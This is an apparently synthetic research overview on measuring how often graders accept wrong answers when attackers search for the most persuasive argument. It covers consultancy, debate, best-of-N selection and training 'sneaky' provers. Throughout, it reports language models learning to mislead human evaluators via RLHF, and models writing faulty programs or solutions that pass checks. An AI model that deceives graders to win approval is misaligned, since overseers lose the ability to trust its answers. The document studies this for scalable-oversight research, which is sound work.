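# Searching for the most persuasive wrong argument to estimate worst-case grader accuracy

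## What the search measures

Training and testing AI systems depends heavily on graders. A grader is a person or a language model that reads an answer, usually with an argument for it, and decides whether the answer is correct. Researchers usually measure a grader's accuracy on a batch of answers whose correctness they already know, so the result reflects only the errors that happen to be in that batch. A harsher test takes a wrong answer, searches for the argument most likely to convince the grader of it, and measures how often the grader is convinced. This test is useful because a grader may have to judge arguments that a person or a training process has shaped to win approval.

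QuALITY is a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, many of them old science-fiction stories. One question asks whether beings called Belphins are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots. A language model chose the alien race, arguing that the Belphins had come to Earth and taken over its government, and quoted a character who insists that everybody is happy. The human grader objected that the quotation didn't show that the Belphins aren't robots. A later version of the model chose the same wrong answer, but argued that the Belphins come from another solar system, breathe different air and have a different physiology, and cited passages from the story. This time the grader wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

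*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the experiment that produced both arguments. The second version of the model had gone through a round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict human ratings and the language model is then trained to score highly on it. Thirty-five evaluators judged outputs from both versions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. On questions that both versions got wrong, they accepted 41.0% of the first version's answers and 65.1% of the second's. The share of wrong answers that a grader accepts as correct is called the fooling rate. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, but the reward model had learned to imitate earlier human verdicts on answers and arguments, so it gave higher scores to whatever people had found convincing.

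### Ordinary errors and selected ones

Many of the errors that a language model makes unprompted are easy to spot. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the untrained version of the model began one answer by defending option A and ended it by defending option B. On a programming task, its faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. A grader who catches errors like these gets a good score, but that score mostly reflects accuracy on easy cases.

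Suppose there are ten possible arguments for one wrong answer, and the grader would accept nine of them 20% of the time and the tenth 70% of the time. A researcher who draws arguments at random would measure a fooling rate of 25%, while one who finds the tenth argument would measure 70%. There is no gap if the choice of argument doesn't affect the verdict, as with a grader who runs every program against a complete set of tests. The gap is widest when the acceptance rate varies a lot from one argument to another.

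Where future errors will come from determines whether the 25% or the 70% is the better guide. The average is fine if errors keep coming from the source that supplied the sample, but training on approval changes that source. To check this, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of predicted approval. In a follow-up on 160 of the questions, the fooling rate rose far less with that training than with training on predicted approval.

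### The procedure

The researcher starts with questions whose true answers she knows but hides from the grader. She needs a more reliable way to find the truth than the grader has, because otherwise she couldn't tell when the grader had been fooled. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld information from the grader. Annotators who had read a whole QuALITY story without a time limit supplied the correct answer, while the grader saw only an argument and short excerpts from the story. Wen and colleagues let evaluators see the passage but limited their time, and for programs they used an average of 34 unit tests per problem to determine the truth. Such labels are imperfect. Michael and colleagues estimated from their participants' doubts about the official answers that even an ideal grader would agree with the labels only about 92.5% of the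 time.

Choosing which wrong answer to argue for is already part of the search. QuALITY questions have four options, and Michael and colleagues used the incorrect one that annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Khan, Hughes and colleagues also used the best distractor in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), partly because language models tend to concede when they have to defend a hopeless answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues picked a wrong option at random in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A random distractor is presumably easier to reject, so fooling rates from the two designs aren't directly comparable, even on questions from the same dataset.

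An attacker (a model or a person) then writes arguments for the wrong answer under fixed rules, and these rules affect the result. Khan and colleagues capped each argument from a lone adviser at 300 words because their language-model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. They also gave the adviser a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it appears in the story. When they removed the quotations and left only free argument, judges became less accurate because the advocate of a wrong answer could lie more easily.

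When the attacker produces several candidate arguments, the researcher usually has a judge model score them and keeps the highest-scoring of the N candidates (best-of-N). The judge is a language model that often stands in for a human grader.

The grader then reads the chosen argument. Some of the arguments the grader sees must be for right answers, because a grader who realized that every answer was wrong could reject them all and score perfectly. The common setup is consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The grader decides without being told whether the assigned answer is right. In most versions, the grader can first question the consultant for a few rounds. Michael et al. assigned the answer at random, while Khan et al. and Kenton et al. ran their language-model judges on every question twice, once with the consultant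 arguing for each answer.

The argument found by the search should be compared with an unselected argument for the same wrong answer. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the difficulty of the answer with the quality of the argument. The reading task of Wen and colleagues meets this condition. They computed the fooling rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Because each question had two options, both versions must have defended the same answer. No evaluator saw a question twice or knew which version had written the argument.

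### The worst case, and for whom

Write $G(q,a,z)$ for the probability that the grader accepts answer $a$ to question $q$ after reading argument $z$. Let $W(q)$ be the set of wrong answers to the question, and $Z(q,a)$ the set of arguments for $a$ that a stated class of attackers could produce. Worst-case accuracy, on wrong answers, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\min_{a \in W(q),\; z \in Z(q,a)} \bigl(1 - G(q,a,z)\bigr)\right].$$

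For each question, the search looks for the combination of wrong answer and argument that the grader is least likely to reject. Worst-case accuracy is the chance that the grader rejects that combination, averaged over questions. Taking a minimum over questions as well would measure only the grader's worst question, and nearly every grader has a question on which it does very badly. With two options, there is only one wrong answer, so the search runs over arguments alone. With four options or free-form answers, a researcher who chooses one wrong answer beforehand leaves part of the space unsearched. A real search also tries only some of the arguments in $Z$, so the accuracy it finds may be higher than the true minimum.

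The result depends heavily on the class of attackers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) includes a similar restriction in its definition of a checkable solution-writer: the model must write correct and convincing solutions, and no "sneaky" model from the same family may be able to make the verifier accept an incorrect one. The definition doesn't cover cleverer models from outside the family. The consultancies of Michael and colleagues suggest how much the result can change with the attacker. Judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, but only 60% of the time when human consultants, mostly competitive debaters, did so. The samples were small (76 consultancies with GPT-4 and 96 with people, counting both honest and dishonest ones) and the pool of participants changed during the study, so the size of the gap is uncertain.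 Still, the 87% is probably due more to GPT-4's weakness at lying in 2023 than to the judges' skill.

The formula also treats "the grader" as one thing, and with human graders it usually isn't. Imagine two of them, Ann and Ben, and three arguments for the same wrong answer:

| Argument | Ann accepts | Ben accepts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statistics | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Long quotation | 10% | 90% | 50% |
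| Plain summary | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker who has to send Ann and Ben the same argument will send the plain summary, and their average accuracy will be 40%, but one who knows who is reading will send Ann the statistics and Ben the quotation, and the average will drop to 10%. In general, the average of the graders' individual minimums can't be higher than the minimum of their average, and the gap can be larger when their weaknesses differ more.

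Human graders differ in how easily they are misled. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues with the approval-imitating reward model described above, the error rate went up for 71% of the evaluators. Some of the variation is surely chance, since 250 questions were spread over 35 people. Because the experiment pools the verdicts, its headline figure describes the average grader. An organisation that relies on one reviewer, whose habits a model could learn over time, should worry about the lower figure for an individual grader. If the grader is a language model, the distinction mostly disappears, because every copy is the same model and an argument that works on one will tend to work on all of them.

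### Fooling rate and balanced accuracy

Researchers often report consultancy results as a single number. Khan and colleagues, for instance, average the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer with its accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. This is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Its advantage over a raw percentage is that a grader who accepts everything gets 50% however many of the answers were right.

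Balanced accuracy halves the effect that the search is meant to measure. A grader who accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of (90 + 80) / 2 = 85%. Suppose that selected arguments cut the rejection of wrong answers to 50% and change nothing else. Balanced accuracy falls 15 points, to (90 + 50) / 2 = 70%, but the fooling rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) rises 30 points, from 20% to 50%. Raw accuracy can shrink the effect even more. If 90% of the answers are correct, the same grader's raw accuracy falls only 3 points, from 89% to 86%.

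A balanced accuracy of 70% also doesn't show which kind of error increased. A grader who still rejects 80% of wrong answers but becomes suspicious and accepts only 60% of correct ones scores 70%, even though the grader is fooled no more often than before. The two rates should therefore be reported separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does this when comparing consultancy with debate, where a second model argues against the first. On three pairings of models, debate lowered the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the rate at which they rejected correct answers roughly unchanged. Balanced accuracy would have shown only about half of that improvement. When judges saw a proposed answer without any advocacy, Claude Opus 4.5 endorsed too few correct answers, while the Qwen and Gemini judges endorsed answers too readily. Two graders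 with such different tendencies could have the same balanced accuracy but give an attacker very different opportunities to get wrong answers accepted.

### Where the method comes from

The term "convincing wrong-answer" comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution. They called a solution convincing if their current best reward model rated it highly, and wrong if its final answer was incorrect. For each round of labelling, they generated N solutions per problem and showed human labellers only the K most convincing wrong ones, reasoning that the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Their aim was to collect better training data, not to measure how accurate the labellers were. In a smaller experiment that used a large reward model instead of human labellers,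 they estimated that this kind of selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as uniform labelling.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to testing in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, CriticBench, asks a model to judge whether a given response is correct, and they worried that randomly drawn wrong responses would contain too many obvious errors. For mathematics and general-knowledge questions, they sampled 64 responses per question and selected from those that gave the most frequent wrong answer, preferring longer reasoning. For code, they took wrong programs that passed the most unit tests. They didn't use a grader to select responses, and instead treated an answer's frequency among a model's own mistakes as a proxy for how convincing it was. The strongest pretrained model they tested, PaLM-2-L, reached 54.14% on the code portion, barely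 above guessing, but judging code without running it is hard anyway, and the figure doesn't separate that difficulty from the effect of selection.

Consultancy has a different motive. Michael and colleagues designed their version as a worst-case variant of RLHF. If the people who rate outputs can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, RLHF will train a model to sound true. Consultancy reproduces that situation by making the consultant defend a falsehood half of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise treats it as a simplified version of RLHF oversight. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this proportion is artificial, since a real model may be right much more often. Kenton and colleagues tried to get around this with open consultancy, which counts only the cases where the consultant argues for the answer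 it would have chosen. Their judges were about equally convinced whether that choice was right or wrong, so forcing the consultant to lie isn't the only reason wrong answers convince judges.

Michael and colleagues use "worst-case" to describe the assignment, not the quality of the argument. Each of their consultants made one attempt to persuade the judge, doing the best they could, and nobody produced several attempts and kept the strongest.

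## Sampling many arguments and keeping the most convincing

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N arguments for the same wrong answer, and a judge model picks the most convincing one. The method needs no training, so it works on any model that the researcher can query repeatedly. The N arguments need to differ, so researchers often raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random.

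Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, the judge model, choose between the two answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word). They scored each argument by the log probability that the judge gave to the answer it defended. This score can separate two arguments that would both convince the judge, whereas a verdict of "convincing" or "unconvincing" would leave many arguments tied.

### How strongly selection favours the top

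A researcher with one large pool of arguments can work out the result for many values of N without generating any more. Rank M arguments from 1 (least convincing) to M (most convincing), and suppose that the search draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best. The best draw has rank r or lower only if every draw does, which happens with probability $(r/M)^n$. Subtracting the probability that every draw has rank r−1 or lower gives

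$$P(\text{keep rank } r) = \left(\frac{r}{M}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{M}\right)^n.$$

With 50 arguments and ten draws, the search keeps the top argument with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. It keeps the second-best about 15% of the time, and one of the top ten 89% of the time. Best-of-10 therefore usually finds a strong argument, but not the strongest one in the pool. To estimate the fooling rate for n draws, the researcher multiplies each argument's probability of being kept by the grader's chance of accepting it, then sums the results. The estimate gets noisier as n grows because it increasingly depends on the few highest-ranked arguments.

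The usual measure of how far selection moves a model's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the kept arguments have the same distribution as the model's ordinary ones, and it grows as the two distributions separate. For best-of-n it is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Let u be the share of the model's arguments that score below a given argument. Selection makes that argument $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The formula is the average logarithm of this ratio over the kept arguments.

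| Draws (n) | Chance of keeping the top argument of 50 | KL divergence from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.40 |
| 16 | 28% | 1.84 |
| 32 | 48% | 2.50 |

The formula is exact if the model never produces the same argument twice and the judge model never gives two arguments the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound. In the pool of 50, a search that always kept the top argument would have a divergence of ln 50, or about 3.9, while the formula keeps growing with n. The divergence also doesn't measure persuasion, because a judge model that scored arguments on some irrelevant feature would move the distribution just as far without making the arguments more convincing.

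### Consultants with more draws

Khan and colleagues applied this search to consultancy and measured how the grader's accuracy changed with N. They chose QuALITY questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly, but that fewer than half of a separate group answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. The consultant could read the whole story, while the grader saw only the consultant's arguments and verified quotations over three rounds.

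GPT-4-Turbo both scored the candidate arguments and acted as the grader, without access to the story in either role. This made the search easier, because a selected argument only had to convince the same model that had scored it highly. Such an argument might not convince a person. In each round, the consultant wrote N candidates and the judge model picked one. Because the search chose only the best next argument, it could miss a weaker early argument that would have led to a more convincing one later.

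As N grew, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for correct ones. The share of wrong answers the grader accepted therefore rose faster than the share of correct ones, which by definition lowered its balanced accuracy. With best-of-16 consultants, accuracy was 54% on the questions that Khan and colleagues also gave to people, so the grader was only 8 percentage points more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Language-model graders scored 48% with no consultant, so the consultants' access to the story had barely helped.

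Khan and colleagues suggest that sampling helps the wrong side more because RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, which left the wrong side more room to improve. Extra draws would also give a model more chances to find a deceptive approach. Their debate experiments fit this explanation. Among 16 candidate arguments, the judge model's scores varied much more for the advocate of the wrong answer, so discarding weak candidates helped that side more. However, both advocates in those debates used the search and could attack each other's case, and the grader's accuracy rose as the advocates became more persuasive.

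When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over several verdicts from the grader, GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting should have cancelled some of the mistakes if they were random, so the consultants' arguments usually seem to have fooled the model in the same way each time.

Khan and colleagues also plotted accuracy against win rate for a larger set of consultants and found a downward trend. Their fitted line includes an extra point, at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, that comes from the definition of balanced accuracy rather than from an observation. The part of the line beyond the consultants they tested therefore shouldn't count as further evidence.

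For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped improving after N = 16. Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters at N = 32 used a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.8, which may have made the arguments too varied. The temperature change may not fully explain the result, though. In head-to-head debates with GPT-4-Turbo as grader, the N = 16 version won 53.4% of the time against the N = 4 version but only 50.4% against the N = 8 version, and all three used the same temperature. Differences this small could be noise, but they give little sign that persuasiveness was rising steadily before the temperature changed.

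Consultants used a temperature of 0.4 for a single draw (N = 1) and 0.8 for more than one. Part of any difference between N = 1 and larger values may therefore be due to temperature. Only comparisons among values above 1 isolate the number of draws.

### The same search with human graders

Khan and colleagues also tested 21 people on 47 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo advocates at N = 16 throughout. They selected the 21 from 30 recruits, keeping those who agreed most with the others and wrote the best explanations, without using the true answers. The final group was right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60% in a separate test.

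The 78% accuracy includes consultancies where the consultant argued for the right answer, so it understates how often consultants arguing for the wrong answer succeeded. People chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led to a mistake, and found that in 74% of these the person had failed to extract key evidence from a wrong consultant. Since about half of the consultants were arguing for the wrong answer, wrong consultants must have fooled people at least 33% of the time. The rate would be 44% if all the mistakes involved wrong consultants.

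Only 14% of the mistakes came from gullibility, where someone went along with a wrong consultant despite seeing no plausible evidence. More often, the consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and left out the ones that would have disproved it. When the person asked for contrary evidence, the consultant gave none. An honest consultant with no contrary evidence gives much the same reply as a dishonest one who is hiding it, so people often couldn't tell the two apart by questioning them.

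People judged consultants at N = 1, 4 and 16 during the project, but no comparison isolated N. The first experiment used an older version of GPT-4 with one draw, and the second used GPT-4-Turbo with four. Later experiments changed the prompts, the word limits and the judge model, and every experiment needed new questions because people remember stories they have already discussed. The study shows that a language-model grader's accuracy falls as N rises and that people make many mistakes at N = 16, but not how many of those mistakes people would also have made with unselected arguments.

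### Searching for approval instead of for a falsehood

When a consultant has to defend a wrong answer, every candidate argument is for that wrong answer, so better selection can only make the grader's task harder, provided that the judge model's scores match what the grader finds convincing. In many real uses of best-of-N, the model instead writes its own answers, some right and some wrong, and the search keeps the one the judge model scores highest. Selection can then raise or lower accuracy.

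Suppose a judge model ranks 50 solutions to one problem. The top solution is wrong, the next 24 are right and the bottom 25 are wrong. This is quite a good judge model, since nearly all the solutions in its upper half are right. By the formula above, the kept solution is right 48% of the time with one draw, 87% with five, 67% with 20 and 36% with 50. With still more draws, accuracy approaches zero because the search almost always finds the top solution.

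In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, whose research includes debate as a way to oversee AI, ran this kind of search on 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids). Claude Sonnet 4.6 could solve the questions sometimes but not usually, so accuracy could rise or fall. Sonnet wrote 50 solutions per question, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each was correct by answering "yes" or "no". Each solution's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

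On the ten LiveCodeBench questions, going from one draw to 20 increased the judge model's approval and reduced the share of kept programs that were correct. On ARC-AGI-1, with the same solver, judge model and selection rule, the same increase in draws raised the share of correct solutions by about 20 points. Searching for approval therefore does not always reduce accuracy, and a researcher would have to test each kind of task separately. With so few questions, the curves are rough, and they get noisier with more draws.

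Arcadia Alignment then added a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong, and in some runs a rebuttal from the solver. This made the search nested. For each solution, the researchers averaged the judge model's scores across critiques, giving more weight to the critiques that lowered the score the most, as if the critic had picked the best of m. They then applied best-of-n to the solutions using these averages. With 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, this took about 52,500 calls per question, almost all for rebuttals, compared with 50 for a search over solutions alone. It cost roughly $500 per question, plus $3 for judging.

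Adding a critic removed the drop in accuracy on LiveCodeBench, even without selection among critiques. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on average, but it had a large effect on some questions, mainly where a strong critic could compute a case in which the program failed. A rebuttal helped on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but reduced accuracy on the formal proofs.

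One such case shows that a convincing critique can be unsound. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree, and the program used a wrong formula. A weak critique included checks of several small cases, which the formula seemed to match, and left the judge model's approval at 0.59. A stronger one included the claim that for a centre with two branches of length one, the answer should be 4 but the formula gives 6. The judge model's approval fell to 0.0. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. The critique correctly rejected the program, but the 4 that apparently lowered the judge model's approval was also wrong.

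A related search keeps drawing until a solution passes a check. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied this for mathematics problems, with a verifier that accepts any solution whose final answer matches the reference. They drew up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many draws it took to get both a solution that passed and one that failed. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. They rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that needed two draws, 35% for three or four draws, and 49% for five to eight. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the first and the last probably isn't.

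It would be easy to misread this as showing that every extra draw makes an accepted solution less trustworthy. The groups contain different problems, and the ones that needed more draws are harder. Rao and colleagues give the probability that an accepted solution is unsound as

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\epsilon},$$

where α is the model's chance of solving the problem properly and ε is the verifier's chance of accepting an unsound solution. If ε is 5%, then about 5% of accepted solutions are unsound when the model solves the problem half the time, but 49% are unsound when it solves the problem one time in 20. The number of draws doesn't appear in the expression. A larger budget matters because it brings in problems on which almost nothing passes honestly.

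These false positives also differ from the wrong answers in consultancy. Their final answers matched the reference, and reviewers often rejected them because the reasoning was unsound. The finding is about unsound arguments for answers that are mostly right, so it can't be converted into a fooling rate for wrong answers.

Another experiment by Rao and colleagues comes closer to that. They replaced a fifth of the reference answers with 0, so that the verifier would reward a known error, and sampled solutions from Llama-3.1-8B. The search found a solution matching the false reference 4.3% of the time with two draws per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If each draw independently had a 2.2% chance of success, the rates would be about 4.3% after two draws and 30% after 16. Repeated sampling alone can therefore explain most of the increase, without the model becoming any better at deceiving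 the verifier.

### Revising an argument instead of drawing another

People usually improve an argument by finding its weak point and rewriting it, rather than by writing 16 new versions. Khan and colleagues tested an automated form of this, called critique and refinement. A critic model that could read the story wrote several critiques of a draft, a judge model chose the most helpful one, and the model that wrote the draft revised it accordingly.

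Revised arguments were more persuasive than single drafts, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of calls. In debates with GPT-4-Turbo as grader, an advocate using the best of eight sampled arguments won 57.3% of the time against one that combined four samples with eight critiques, although the second used twice as many calls to the writer and critic. Khan and colleagues conclude that recognising a good argument is easier than producing a useful critique. Revision also led some advocates of wrong answers to concede, because the critic could ask for evidence that didn't exist.

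The comparison somewhat favours best-of-N, because GPT-4-Turbo both picked the winning drafts and judged the debates. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates instead, the best-of-8 debater's win rate against the same opponent fell from 57.3% to 50.2%, so part of its advantage probably came from choosing drafts that suited GPT-4-Turbo in particular. The experiment also allowed only one revision and used models from 2023, so it provides little evidence about what a newer model could do over many revisions.

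Rao and colleagues found more benefit from revision, in a different setting. When two draws both failed, they gave the model its failed solution and the correct answer and asked for a corrected derivation. Models trained on the results did about as well as models trained on the best of 16 draws, with roughly a fifth of the computation. The method needed a filter, however, because a model that knows the required answer may invent steps that seem to lead there. This tendency suggests that revision towards a fixed conclusion could be a productive way to search for persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

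Revision can reach arguments that independent sampling almost never will. Best-of-n can't make any argument more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If a model would write a particularly deceptive argument once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 produces it at most 0.16% of the time, and it would take about 6,900 draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. Revision can build such an argument in steps because each draft starts from the previous one, so a sentence that was unlikely at the start may be a natural addition to the third version.

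The attacker's ability limits what sampling can find. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, graded by GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 draws won 77.4% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draw. It won only 42.3% against a single draw from Claude 2.1, a stronger model. The extra draws found the best of what GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to write, but this was still less persuasive than Claude 2.1's ordinary output.

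Independent sampling also starts again with every question. If the search finds a style of argument that always persuades the judge model, the attacker is no more likely to use it on the next question. Arcadia Alignment mention this as a limit of their method, since reinforcement learning could favour tricks that work on the judge model across many questions. A model trained this way would need to find such a trick only once.

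## Training a model to convince the grader

Reinforcement learning searches for persuasive arguments by training the attacker. The attacker writes an argument, a judge model or reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring arguments more likely. This loop repeats for tens to thousands of steps. It produces a new model, which the researcher can test on questions not used in training.

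Radhakrishnan describes an early example in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. A version of Claude 2 read a QuALITY story and wrote one opening statement for each of two answers. A judge model that couldn't see the story then chose between them. The reward for each statement was the judge's logit (the raw score behind a probability) for its answer minus the logit for the other answer. If the judge favoured answer A by nine to one, the reward was about +2.2 for the statement supporting A and about −2.2 for the one supporting B. The attacker therefore got a higher reward for making the judge more confident in the answer it was arguing for, even when the verdict stayed the same.

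*ToMAP* (2025), which trains one model to change another's opinion, uses a different reward: the rise in the listener's agreement with a claim, divided by the most it could have risen. Moving the listener from 80% to 90% agreement earns as much reward as moving it from 0% to 50%, so training still pushes the persuading model to improve when the listener is nearly convinced.

### What the attacker keeps

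Training changes the attacker's weights, so what it learns on one question carries over to the next. Radhakrishnan's debaters trained on 1,586 questions and then argued about 500 others, where later versions generally won more debates than earlier ones. Best-of-N sampling improved the trained debaters further, so a single argument sampled from a trained attacker isn't the strongest attack available.

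Training can also make a rare argument common. Most training setups include a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r(z)$ the reward for argument $z$ and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the model that achieves the best balance of reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, the original model writes a deceptive argument once in 10,000 attempts. If that argument earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β = 0.1, the factor $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The ideal trained model then writes the deceptive argument 69% of the time, compared with at most 0.16% for best-of-16.

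Real training may fall well short of this ideal because it can only reinforce arguments that the attacker actually writes. It usually reaches unlikely arguments gradually, by reinforcing a slightly more deceptive version at each stage. If the intermediate versions don't score any better than ordinary arguments, training may never reach the unlikely arguments.

### Models that learn to mislead from approval alone

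A model can become misleading without being told to defend a wrong answer, as in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier. In one run, the reward model imitated people's verdicts on QuALITY arguments. In a second, it had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses and pick the better one.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to write programs. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes to judge each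 program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Time limit | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

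The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first reading run, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points while the evaluators' error rate rose by 15.6. Since correctness was almost unchanged, the evaluators must also have rejected more of the right answers. In the other two runs, nearly all the extra errors must have come from accepting wrong answers. The fooling rate rose by similar amounts in both reading runs, even though the overall error rate rose about twice as much in the first run.

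The evaluators were still careful, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's full tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full tests. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

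These results are from 2024, on models with 7 billion parameters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, which they think may explain a significant part of the findings. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

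The challenge matters most for estimating how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, and the table shouldn't be used for that. The challenge matters less for measuring graders. If the bugs affected only the training, the trained models still fooled the evaluators as often as the table shows, so they can still serve as attackers for testing graders.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses. On a benchmark about selling products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These results don't measure how often a grader accepts wrong answers.

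### Models trained to defend wrong answers

Rewarding the attacker for being both wrong and convincing makes more sense as a way to measure a grader's worst case. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used two models from the GPT-4 family, a large "prover" that wrote solutions to grade-school math problems and a much smaller "verifier" that scored them. The prompt told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct if it was told to be helpful and incorrect if it was told to be sneaky.

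In each round of training, the researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers, and then trained the prover against it. The sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It took more steps to reach that point in later rounds, because the verifiers had been trained on earlier deceptions.

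Kirchner and colleagues measured robustness by this number of steps. They trained separate attackers against each verifier and counted the steps until at least 95% of an attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack beat verifiers with ten times that computing power within 8,000 steps. The measure shows how much training it takes to fool a grader, which a fooling rate alone doesn't show.

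The evidence on human graders is much weaker. In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution and judged solutions from the helpful prover, the original model and a model trained only for correctness. Only a pilot study with ten people and a one-minute limit included the sneaky solutions. People labelled a fairly high share of these correctly, but the share fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. In the same pilot, people's accuracy didn't change significantly across three rounds of solutions from a prover trained only for approval. This is a small reason to doubt that fatigue explains the whole decline, but the finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge still needs a proper test.

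A flaw in the setup could also make a grader look more accurate than it is. In the first round, a very small classifier could learn to tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones almost perfectly, using superficial features. A grader that picked up on the same features could reject wrong solutions without checking the mathematics. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance.

The reward can also combine approval with an incentive to deceive, as in an experiment with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gave a one-word clue, and its true score was the number of good words that a simulated player guessed before guessing a bad one. A flawed overseer estimated this score but ignored two of the four bad words. When the model trained only on the overseer's estimate, that estimate averaged 4.22 and the true score averaged 2.78. The researchers then added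 a bonus that grew with the gap between the flawed overseer's score and a reliable overseer's score. The estimate fell slightly, to 4.00, and the true score fell much further, to 1.73. Training for approval alone had therefore not produced the much worse clues that the flawed overseer would have rated almost as highly.

The same experiment shows that training doesn't always beat sampling. With the bonus in place, a search that picked the best of eight random clues had a true score of 1.12, lower than the trained model's. The trained models hadn't fully converged, and the search scored every clue exactly, so it could exploit quirks of the simulated player that the language model had trouble learning.

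### How the arguments change

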